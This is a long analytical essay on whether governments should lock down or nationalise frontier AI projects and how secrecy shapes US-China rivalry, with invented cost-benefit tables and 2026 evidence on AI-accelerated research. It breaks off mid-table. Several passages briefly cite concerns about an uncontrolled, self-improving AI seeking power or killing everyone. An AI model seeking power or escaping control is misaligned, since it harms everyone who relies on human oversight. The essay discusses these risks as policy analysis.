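When everyday advances in AI are valuable and the final prize is large, the bargain may work only if the gap between the states is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both states accept the bargain when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more, the leader would rather keep everything and race. A bigger final prize can help, because it makes the leader more afraid of being overtaken and so more willing to share.

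In the main version of this model, both states know exactly how large the gap is. In the example, a laggard that was two discoveries behind but thought it was one behind would turn down an agreement that suited both sides. Lockdown makes such mistakes more likely. In extensions of the model, Stafford and Trager show that an agreement can hold despite some doubt about whether each side is complying. They add that a leader can profit from a discovery in the market only by revealing that it has one, which limits what it can hide, though less so if it uses its best systems internally. One simple rule they suggest is for the leader to share all its research up to a certain date, which would protect its newest methods.

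The bargain is poorly suited to a race between superpowers for a decisive advantage. The laggard agrees to let the leader reach the breakthrough first, and the leader does not share the final discovery. Accepting can still be the laggard's best choice in the model, because it would probably lose the race and has no other options there. But a nuclear-armed state could sabotage or attack the project instead, and help with older technology is a small reward for giving up its independence. The offer would be more attractive to countries with no realistic hope of winning, which could get useful AI without paying to develop it. Each country that accepted would leave the leader with one fewer competitor to watch.

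## Government takeover of AI development as a signal to rivals

To keep a promise of restraint, a government needs some control over the companies that build AI. It may also want control to keep spies out or to get ahead. Rivals can't easily tell these motives apart, so they will judge a takeover partly by the form it takes.

No government has yet nationalised a leading AI company, so claims about how rivals would respond are predictions. But Washington and Beijing have already reacted to some of each other's smaller steps.

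### From security rules to a single classified project

In the mildest form of state control, the government sets security standards and private companies keep building and selling AI. The government may need to compel them, because no company wants to bear the cost of strict security alone. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, adds in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that American employers can't reject non-citizens on security grounds unless the government requires it.

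A government can go further and become a customer, paying companies to develop AI and helping them get chips and electricity. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal was closer to this than its "Manhattan Project" label suggests. It called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Tegmark, 2024, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*), but the specific steps it listed were long-term contracts for AI and cloud companies and priority for their supplies. A foreign reader would probably remember the label and the word "racing" better than the contracting details.

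Government and companies could also run a project jointly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, from AI researchers to former special forces operators. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists asked doubted that the government could run a superintelligence project day to day. Harris and Harris therefore expect a public-private partnership, probably under the Department of Energy. Companies would build the systems, while officials would supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Private investors would pay for much of the work and earn a return on models that were safe to sell.

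The most extreme form of government takeover is a single classified project that the government owns and runs. Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, though not necessarily one that owned the companies. As Harris and Harris summarise his argument, frightening demonstrations or attacks would alarm the security agencies, and proposals that had seemed outrageous would reach the president. Belfield thinks full nationalisation very unlikely because buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, while seizing them would bring lawsuits and could damage the whole stock market. These are good reasons in normal times, but Aschenbrenner was forecasting what a government would do in an emergency.

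### What a foreign observer could still see

Each form of control changes what a rival can learn and what it has to worry about. The entries below are judgments about typical cases, so a particular project could differ.

| Form of control | Who commands the system | Do products still show what it can do? | Who could expose a secret plan? | Does a surprise move become easier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
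| Security rules | Company executives | Mostly | Staff, investors and customers of several companies | Hardly |
| Government contracts | Executives, with officials as an important customer | Partly, since officials may get versions nobody else sees | Staff on the contract and many people around them | A little |
| Public-private partnership | Officials for large decisions, companies for daily work | Only for models that officials agree to release | People in several companies, and the legislators who oversee them | Yes, but many people would have to cooperate |
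| Single classified project | The president and a short chain of command | No | A small group whom the law can punish for talking | Yes |

A takeover would replace several competing executives with a single leader who also commands an army and the intelligence services. That would make hostile use of the system easier to organise, though it would also make it clear to a foreign government whom to negotiate with. Private control is not necessarily safer. Harris and Harris worry that a company's automated researchers could come to be controlled by a handful of people, or even one.

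They also want an "offramp" that lets some of a national project's AI reach ordinary businesses. Their reasons are economic, but the offramp would also give foreign analysts models to test. However, officials would choose what to release and when, so the released models could fall further behind the project's most advanced ones without outsiders knowing.

A plan is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows about a planned surprise attack has an independent 1% chance of exposing it in time. The chance that at least one of them does is about 18% if 20 people know and about 87% if 200 know. Real people influence one another, and the threat of prison would lower the 1%. Still, a rival has some reason to feel safer when a plan needs many participants.

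Harris and Harris see a conflict here, because good security requires a small group and a small group can abuse its power. They suggest that several people should have to approve major decisions independently, that overseers should talk directly to researchers, and that the law should protect whistleblowers. They mean these checks to protect American democracy. The checks would also make a surprise attack harder to arrange, but Beijing would benefit only if it believed they worked.

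Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the United States could not conceal even a classified superintelligence project, because it would use too much energy. Intelligence specialists told them that splitting the project among distant sites wouldn't help, because the links between sites would be too vulnerable. China would therefore know that the project existed, but not how close it was to success.

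Secrecy may also lead a government to misjudge its rivals. Belfield argues that secrecy and compartmentalisation contributed to Cold War panics, including the missile gap, by preventing people from checking one another's facts. If a takeover moves the best-informed AI researchers into a secret project, fewer outside experts will be able to tell the government if its estimate of China is wrong.

### Objections to a Manhattan Project

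Hendrycks and colleagues call the government project a "Monopoly" strategy and think it depends on the bad assumption that rivals would wait quietly for the outcome. China would have to accept American dictates if the project worked, and an uncontrolled AI might kill everyone, including people in China, if it failed. Their theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicts that China would sabotage the project instead.

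This objection is strongest against a project whose declared goal is dominance. A government could instead say it was taking over the laboratories to keep terrorists out, but a rival would have trouble checking whether this was the real reason.

The plan Harris and Harris propose would give a rival good reason to be suspicious. They want the project to disrupt similar projects abroad from the beginning, and the first of its three main tasks would be to delay China's progress. One of its key products would be what they call AI-powered "denial capabilities", but their published text blacks out the description. A Chinese analyst can learn from this text that two influential Americans want the project to have an offensive purpose, and has to guess what that purpose is. The plan is not the American government's, but the analyst would also have to guess how many officials agree with it.

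Harris and Harris accept that China would probably respond to a government takeover by speeding up its own work and trying to disrupt the American project. They think sabotage is just as likely if private companies keep building superintelligence on their own, and that China is already trying about as hard as it can. That last claim is doubtful, for reasons given below.

Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, objects for a different reason. He calls a race to AGI a "suicide race", because nobody knows how to control an AI that can rapidly improve itself. He would rather the United States build powerful AI tools for particular purposes.

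If he is right, American good intentions would do little to calm a well-informed rival, because the rival would fear an accident as much as an attack. But he treats loss of control as almost inevitable, which no one can show. His argument also applies to any company that tries to build the same system. A state takeover would increase the danger only if it sped up the work or left fewer people free to object, and could reduce it if the government used its new powers to stop the work.

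### Would rivals notice the difference?

One reply to the critics is that rivals already treat private laboratories as instruments of the state, as Chinese military researchers did after AlphaGo. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that companies are funding several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence.

Recent American policy has blurred the distinction between private and government AI projects. *消息称美机构采用Anthropic Mythos模型对政府软件开展安全审计* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises American reporting on Mythos, the Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Chinese readers could learn from it that an American cyber defence agency was using Mythos to check government software, and that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had tested it in classified settings. They could also learn that the White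 House had suddenly told Anthropic, in which the government owned no stake, to bar foreigners from Fable, a public version with more safeguards. Fable then went offline worldwide until about the start of July.

But the same article also gives evidence that Anthropic is not an obedient arm of the state. The company had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its AI in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. A full government takeover would remove this kind of resistance, which is one of the few things about the present system that ought to reassure Beijing.

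How much a takeover alarms a rival depends on what the rival already believed about the government's aims. Suppose a government seeking dominance would nationalise its laboratories 60% of the time, and one that feared only theft would do so 10% of the time. A rival that initially saw a 30% chance that the government sought dominance would raise its estimate to 72% after a takeover, while one that started at 80% would raise it to 96%. A takeover therefore changes the estimate of an already suspicious rival much less than that of one that is still unsure.

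Another reply is that a government running a single project could make promises that competing firms can't. If Anthropic stopped training new models, OpenAI and Google could carry on, but a government in charge of all three could stop them together. Foreign inspectors would also have only one organisation to watch.

This advantage comes from the government's authority over the companies, which a law could provide without secrecy or public ownership. The United States has so far relied on voluntary promises. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) mentions a "Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment" that the White House reached on 29 September with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Because the companies' promises are voluntary, they are a poor basis for a promise to China.

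Harris and Harris add that democratic oversight would make an American project more credible than a Chinese one. It might be more credible to American voters and allies, but Congress has no duty to protect China, and a new president could change the project's purpose. The people in charge might also not want to reassure Beijing. None of the national security professionals Harris and Harris interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously, although the pair support developing technical ways to enforce a future agreement.

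### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States build frontier AI together with allied governments and private companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs and got some access while the United States kept the leading role. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The national project comes first for security, but last for avoiding harmful races, avoiding conflict and preventing misuse. The allied project comes first on everything except security, where it is second, and feasibility, where it is last. The rankings are his own judgments, and he doesn't claim that they settle the debate.

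His main argument about rival fear is that a joint project would make a surprise attack harder to plan in secret. One national leader could secretly decide to use advanced AI against an enemy, but could not easily persuade several allies and companies to join without anyone finding out. A joint project would also have to tell its members when a large training run would happen, how long it would last, and how much computing power and what data it would use. The partners could pass some of this information to rivals, along with edited safety assessments. They would also pay for larger data centres one step at a time, so no member could easily afford a secret project of similar size.

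The argument is sound but incomplete, because the allies might have little power to prevent an attack. In the version Belfield thinks most likely, Washington makes the decisions and only informs or consults its partners. The computers are in the United States, and American security agencies guard them. A president could therefore use the system without asking anyone. The allies could protest or leave, but perhaps only afterwards.

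Besides fearing surprise, Beijing could see the partnership as a rich coalition that intended to stay ahead forever. Belfield wants it to have a clear lead, to buy the best chips first and perhaps exclusively, and to keep China out. He accepts that rivals might feel threatened and would want verifiable commitments from it. Those commitments would have to cover what the coalition did with its lead, as well as how suddenly it might act.

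Including more people also raises the risk of leaks. A partner's official who could warn the world about an attack could also pass the weights to a spy. If the allied project leaked its methods, it might frighten China less simply because its lead had shrunk.

### An open programme on the Apollo model

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, suggest modelling an AGI programme on Apollo. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology for many uses. Each cost about 0.4% of American output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. The AGI programme would pay for education, energy, safety research and uses such as health care. It would also include careful diplomacy with China, because Chessen and Martell fear that a secret military project could start a race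 that the United States might lose, given how good China is at building power stations and data centres.

They reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" whose owner automatically wins. If they are right, rivals have less to fear from any project, secret or not. But a government that believes AGI is such a weapon won't relax just because the American project has civilian managers.

Apollo is an awkward precedent for avoiding races because it was a response to Soviet successes in space, and the Soviet Union responded in turn with a secret Moon programme. During the same years, the United States built nuclear missiles and spy satellites in separate military programmes. Beijing could reasonably suspect that the United States was running a secret AGI programme alongside an open one.

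Openness would still help in some ways. A public budget would show roughly how much the programme could build, and thousands of participants could notice if its purpose changed. Schools and hospitals would use its AI, which would reveal much of what the AI could do. Chessen and Martell also want to protect expensive models from theft, so the programme would keep some secrets. It would come fairly close to keeping its methods secret while revealing its capabilities, which seems more promising than declaring the programme peaceful and relying on China to believe it.

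### What Americans infer from Chinese secrecy

Harris and Harris provide a documented example of one side reading the other's security measures as a sign of dangerous intentions. They report that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports, that local officials told recruiters to leave its staff alone, and that a provincial Communist Party committee screened potential investors. They list these measures among reasons to believe that China is making superintelligence a national priority. They may be right, but a government that only feared losing trade secrets could take the same steps.

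They also predict that Chinese deliveries of generators and transformers to American data centres will slow, and say this will be a sign that China is secretly diverting the parts to its own projects. They add that China would never announce this and that Americans would blame ordinary supply problems. By this reasoning, even a delay that looked entirely ordinary would count as evidence of a secret plan. Air Force analysts reasoned similarly when they explained why nobody could find the missing Soviet missiles.

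Some China specialists read the evidence differently. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to make practical use of AI and are not aiming for AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on progress other than AGI to both Beijing's policies and the constraints on the industry. Both accounts fit Rendall and colleagues' view that China is not yet racing as hard as it can, so an American Manhattan Project could still make it speed up.

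Chinese companies may be changing faster than their government. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the laboratory Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to have begun taking AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

China also restricts exports of its own technology. In 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, China added recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees, to its list of controlled exports. Such a control protects how an algorithm is built without hiding what it can do, because people abroad can still use the app and see how well it works.

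### How Beijing has reacted to American restrictions

The clearest Chinese reactions concern Mythos, which Anthropic announced but did not release to everyone. In June, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called it a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone, according to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026). *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes security companies and leading universities building up defensive and offensive abilities. *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reports that by the end of June a Chinese model rivalled Mythos at finding software flaws, which in turn worried the American government.

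This is weak evidence that secrecy caused an arms race, even though the events resemble a small one. Zhou's company sells protection against hackers, so he had a commercial reason to sound the alarm. The Chinese developers had also probably started work before Mythos became famous. Most importantly, they were responding to an ability they knew about but could not use. Their position was more like Stalin's after Hiroshima, when he knew the bomb worked, than Flyorov's when he inferred a secret bomb project because papers on fission had stopped appearing in journals.

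Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, made a similar complaint in September. He wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a new stage in hacking and put important Chinese infrastructure at risk. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

In 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the article, Chen comes closer to criticising American secrecy. He accused unnamed countries of using blacklists, technology controls and "closed-source ecosystems" to hold others back in the name of national security. Closed-source companies don't release their models' weights, and American companies have mostly chosen this approach for their own reasons. Chen nevertheless blamed governments, which supports the view that Beijing doesn't draw a firm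 line between American companies and the American state. But he complained that China couldn't get the technology, not that the United States was hiding how powerful its AI was.

There is even less evidence that China is alarmed by models that companies keep entirely internal. Reports that Anthropic and OpenAI staff were debating this practice appeared only in late November, so China has had little time to form a considered response. It is plausible that Beijing would treat such a policy as preparation for an attack, but this prediction has not been tested.

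Chinese observers may also distrust an offer of restraint. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed this as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. A secret decision to slow down would reassure Beijing even less than this public call did.

By contrast, Beijing has been calm in public about measures that sounded more alarming. On 19 September President Trump promised an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, a branch of the American military (*Trump Announces New 'AI Force', Maintains Pro-AI Stance Despite Warnings*, 2026). Ten days later he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry had already said that it respected the American wording, according to CNA's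 *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Jiang Yuhao, a Chinese scholar, criticised the change on economic grounds, arguing that a new name would not spread AI's benefits beyond the technology industry (*Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*). The ministry made its statement just after a summit and had good reason to be polite, so the statement is weak evidence of what Chinese intelligence analysts thought.

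The Super Intelligence Force that Trump created is a task force, not a branch of the military. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, it has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do, reportedly including how to handle AI incidents. Its advice could range from mild rules to a national project. Beijing may notice that an intelligence chief is in charge, but so far there is no takeover for it to react to.

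Official Chinese writing suggests that the government takes the dangers of very advanced AI increasingly seriously. According to The Straits Times, a safety framework from China's internet regulator warned in 2025 that AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence and then seek power. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival after an intelligence explosion. jacquesthibs reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest such language in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may see the article as only the journal's own view, and it did not call for slowing down.

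If Chinese leaders share these fears, they would worry about an American superintelligence project even if they trusted American motives, and they would have more reason to want an agreement. The two governments agreed in September to hold a regular AI dialogue, and they have discussed a channel for reporting incidents. On 20 November, a day after meeting President Xi, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

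The task force will probably report in early 2027. If it recommends a larger government role, American officials could use the dialogue to explain the purpose and limits of that role before Chinese analysts have to guess. The explanation would prove little by itself, but Chinese officials could ask questions about it.

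## How the speed of progress and the ease of attack change the balance

A government considering a larger role in AI has to judge whether a lockdown would prevent more harm than it caused. The initial hypothesis was that a lockdown helps when AI progress is fast and attack is easy, but backfires when progress is slower.

Lockdown lowers the chance that a rival steals the project's work. It may also raise the chance that the rival attacks the project, and lower the chance that the two sides agree to hold back. It is therefore worthwhile if

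Tighter security around an AI project does more good than harm when (fall in the chance of theft × harm of a theft) > (rise in the chance of attack × harm of an attack) + (fall in the chance of agreement × value of an agreement).

### A fast case and a slow case

The numbers below are invented. They compare lockdown with an open project, which publishes its work and has ordinary commercial security.

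| Effect of lockdown | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft falls from 60% to 20% | 0.4 × 50 = +20 | 0.4 × 10 = +4 |
| Chance of attack rises by 5 points | 0.05 × 100 = −5 | 0.05 × 100 = −5 |
| Chance of agreement falls by 5 points (fast) or 25 points (slow) | 0.05 × 60 = −3 | 0.25 × 60 = −15 |
| Net | +12 | −16 |

A theft does more harm when progress is fast because it takes away the time the leader meant to spend on safety, as in the stolen-lead example. If progress is slow, the leader still has time after a theft, and the stolen model may be out of date before it matters much. Lockdown does more damage to agreements when progress is slow, because governments would have years to negotiate and secrecy would lengthen the hidden lag that makes restraint hard to sustain. When progress is fast, governments might not have time to agree on anything, so lockdown would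 do less harm.

The result in the slow case depends almost entirely on agreements. If no agreement were ever possible, lockdown would produce a net loss of only 1 (4 − 5), and a small change in any of the numbers would reverse that. A government sure that its rival would never accept limits could ignore most of the warning.

The result for fast progress depends on how bad an attack would be. In the table, an attack is twice as harmful as a theft, but a government that feared nuclear war might rate it at 340, and lockdown would then only break even. An agreement may also be worth more when progress is fast, since it could stop a hurried project from losing control of its system. If an agreement was worth 200 and lockdown made it 10 percentage points less likely, the result for fast progress would be −5.

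### Fear of a fast, hidden lead

Fast progress also makes a hidden lead most frightening, because a rival may have only weeks to act before it is too late. If lockdown raises the chance of attack by 25 points instead of 5, the fast case becomes 20 − 25 − 3 = −8, and the hypothesis fails in the conditions where it was supposed to work. The break-even point is a rise of 17 points.

This is a difference between two risks, though, and an open project that was pulling far ahead would also alarm its rivals. If the open project faced a 10% risk of attack, lockdown would stop being worthwhile only if it raised that risk above 27%. According to Rendall and colleagues, evidence of an intelligence explosion would make a preventive attack more likely, and lockdown could also hide some of that evidence.

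Eric Drexler, who writes about the long-term effects of technology, argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that a state which believes it is losing, rightly or wrongly, may take extreme steps. He gives the example of a nuclear explosion high above the sea near an enemy's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres inland without directly hurting anyone. The attacker would be betting that the victim would respond in the same way rather than by killing people. The attacker would not need to know which building held the project, so secrecy would be a poor defence.

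The rival could also start a conflict somewhere else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to become a war.

Suspicion alone seems unlikely to produce a rise of 17 points, because the rival would be risking nuclear war on a guess. Such a rise is more plausible if spies have reported that the project is about to succeed and tight security has ruled out every milder response. So when progress is fast, the hypothesis can hold only if the rival stays uncertain or doubts that the lead will be decisive. The race models give the hypothesis some support, since openness made races riskier when small leads were decisive, but those models don't include attacks.

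### Easy to rob, easy to strike, easy to use as a weapon

"Ease of attack" can mean that a project is easy to steal from, that it is easy to sabotage or bomb, or that AI itself gives attackers an advantage in war. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a laboratory with poor defences against hackers might be easy to steal from but hard to stop by sabotage, because it keeps spare copies of everything in several countries.

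The next table treats theft and attacks on the project separately. Lockdown cuts the chance that theft succeeds from 60% to 20% if theft is easy, as before, and from 20% to 10% if it is hard. Lockdown raises the chance of attack by 5 percentage points if the project is easy to sabotage or bomb, and by 1 point if it is hard. The other numbers are unchanged.

| Stealing from the project | Sabotaging or bombing it | Net value of lockdown, fast progress | Net value of lockdown, slow progress |
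|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | +12 | −16 |
| Easy | Hard | +16 | −12 |
| Hard | Easy | −3 | −19 |
| Hard | Hard | +1 | −15 |

When progress is fast and every kind of attack is easy, lockdown appears to help (+12), but this is also the case where a rival's extra fear could turn the result negative. When progress is fast and attack is hard, lockdown makes little difference, because most thieves would have failed anyway and a frightened rival has no good way to act on its fear.

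If progress is slow and attack is easy, theft is common but each theft does little damage. A government that locked down its AI projects would give up years of possible negotiation to protect something that quickly loses its value. If attack is hard, there is even less to protect. Rendall and colleagues add that better methods will probably let many groups build very advanced AI on ordinary hardware in the long run, in which case a lockdown when progress is slow only delays others from catching up.

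The two middle rows show that the hypothesis is half right about attack. The case for lockdown is stronger when theft is easy and weaker when sabotage and bombing are easy. A government that has heard only that AI is "offence-dominant" therefore can't tell whether to favour lockdown.

Lockdown can do more harm than good when theft is very easy. If thieves would succeed 90% of the time without lockdown and 80% with it, lockdown brings a benefit of only 5 in the fast case, against a harm of 8. Drexler cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered it in 2023. If foreign hackers are already inside the laboratories in the same way, a lockdown could alarm a rival without keeping it out. But Drexler also expects AI to make provably secure software possible fairly early. Laboratories could then prevent many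 thefts through better engineering, without hiding what their systems can do.

The added 5-point risk of attack may be too low if lockdown rules out sabotage, because bombing then becomes more attractive.

The military uses of AI affect both sides of the comparison. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think AI could favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent new biological weapons. A stolen model would then do more harm, and a rival would have more to fear from the leader. If the harm of a theft doubled to 100 and the added risk of attack rose to 25 points, the fast case would be 40 − 25 − 3 = +12, the same as before. Other analysts expect espionage to erode any military advantage before it can be decisive. This reassures a rival only while espionage works, so a successful lockdown would remove that reassurance.

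### The size of the lead

A lead of a few weeks doesn't justify much protection. Suppose the harm of 50 in the fast case assumes a 12-month lead, and shrinks in proportion for shorter leads. With a three-month lead, lockdown would gain 5 and lose 8. It would break even at a little under five months. A 24-month lead would double the gain to 40, so lockdown could raise the risk of attack by up to 37 points before it stopped being worthwhile. But a lead that long is also the most likely to provoke an attack.

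*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that the most reckless competitor may be one that is behind but still within reach of the leader. In their model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy a more capable version, deploy a safer one, or wait to learn more. A laggard that is far behind gives up, while one that has caught up can win without taking shortcuts. A hostile laggard that is moderately behind knows that shortcuts are its only chance, and the leader may take more risks in response.

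In the simpler race models, where the best performer always won and nobody could wait, the race was most dangerous when the competitors were exactly level. The two results differ because of those assumptions, and it isn't obvious which model's assumptions fit AI better. If Stafford and colleagues are right, a lockdown that preserves a moderate lead over a hostile rival could keep that rival at the distance where it takes the most risk, and a theft that brought it level would make the race safer.

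Roussel and colleagues find that moderate uncertainty about the technology makes it easier for both sides to pause, because neither is confident that a sprint would win. Drexler likewise sees doubt about winning as a reason to cooperate, and thinks the most dangerous moment may come when one side becomes sure of winning. Lockdown creates a different kind of uncertainty by hiding how far apart the two states are. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states know that distance but are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, so the model doesn't show that lockdown would have the same calming effect.

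### How fast is AI research going in 2026?

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's November assessment, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

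*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Most of the tests had clear right answers, so the results may not carry over to messier work.

Twice as fast overall means that the researchers themselves have sped up by much more, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her estimate goes as follows:

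1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the methods. If only the methods are speeding up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress.
2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
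3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour still. Cotra guesses about ten times.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to this. If the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but that extrapolation relies on only a few months of data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a model that runs a well-specified experiment as well as a skilled person but is much worse at choosing what to work on. A laboratory using such a model may make little progress, even if it runs experiments ten times faster, because it may run the wrong ones.

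OpenAI's progress appears to have sped up even more. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the training that turns it into a useful assistant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss was falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. But the forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects a one-off catch-up in which OpenAI, having failed to scale up pretraining for two years, released two years of ordinary progress at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no such break in the trend. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain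 from writing longer answers.

By these measurements, the speed of progress is between the slow and fast cases and moving towards the fast one. If capability used to double every year and now doubles every six months, a project with a six-month lead is now twice as capable as its rival, up from 1.4 times. Monthly doubling would make it 64 times as capable. But the lead itself may grow. If the leader has doubled its pace and the rival has not, a six-month lead becomes 18 months after one year.

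A rival would have trouble seeing this acceleration from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by one jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds the internal models. The hidden lag between internal and public models can therefore conceal how fast a project is moving as well as how far it has got.

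Insiders have been unsure too. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but in a private version it called a higher factor plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). If Anthropic could not tell whether it had crossed its own threshold, a government in Beijing or Washington is unlikely to know which case it is in.

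### Lockdown, openness and a policy in between

A project could also guard its weights and methods while showing rivals what its systems can do. Suppose this gives three quarters of full lockdown's protection against theft and does not reduce the chance of an agreement. Suppose also that it adds 2 points to the risk of attack if attack is easy and nothing if attack is hard. The table compares this approach with full lockdown, again using invented numbers. An open project is the baseline, so it scores 0 in every row.

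| Case | Full lockdown | Secret methods, visible capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, attack easy, rival fairly calm | +12 | +13 |
| Fast, attack easy, rival afraid of what it can't see | −8 | +13 |
| Fast, attack easy, rival afraid of the lead itself | −8 | −10 |
| Fast, attack hard | +1 | +4 |
| Slow, attack easy | −16 | +1 |
| Slow, attack hard | −15 | +1 |

The middle policy works well when the rival fears the unknown, but in the third row the rival fears a lead that it can see but can't close. Showing it the leader's capabilities doesn't help, and the added risk of attack is 25 points under either kind of protection. Openness is the best of the three policies in that case, because the rival can copy the leader's methods and catch up. But the leader would have to give up its lead, and few governments would do so willingly.

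Almost all of the advantage of visible capabilities depends on the assumption that the rival believes what it sees. If it doesn't, the project suffers the same diplomatic damage as under lockdown but has less protection, and the result is +7 in the first row and −17 in the slow case with easy attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently tried something like this policy. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's internal loss measurements, even though they give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. He hoped developers could use such figures to set shared limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's curve. A loss curve shows progress but not the methods behind it, so publishing one reveals much less than publishing the methods would.

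Loss can also mislead, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. An analyst in Beijing who watched only the loss would have missed this improvement. A company could also keep to a limit on loss and put its effort into reinforcement learning instead. Broader tests would help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Faster progress would make visible capabilities more useful, but it also makes them harder to show reliably.

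### Choosing without knowing which case it is

Suppose a government that thinks attack is easy has to choose between full lockdown and openness. If it is sure that its rival will stay calm, lockdown is better on average when the chance of fast progress is above 57%, the point at which a gain of 12 if progress is fast balances a loss of 16 if it is slow. If it thinks the rival is as likely as not to be badly frightened when progress is fast, the threshold rises to 89%. If it puts the chance of such fear above 60%, lockdown is never the better choice. The 2026 measurements make fast progress more likely than it seemed a year ago, but they hardly justify 89% confidence.

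A government may be able to delay a lockdown or reverse it later. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, the rival is calm, and the government will learn in six months which case it is in. Waiting leaves the project exposed in the meantime, which in this example loses a third of the protection against theft. Locking down at once and reopening later does some lasting harm, here a quarter of what a permanent lockdown does in the slow case.

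| What the government does | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
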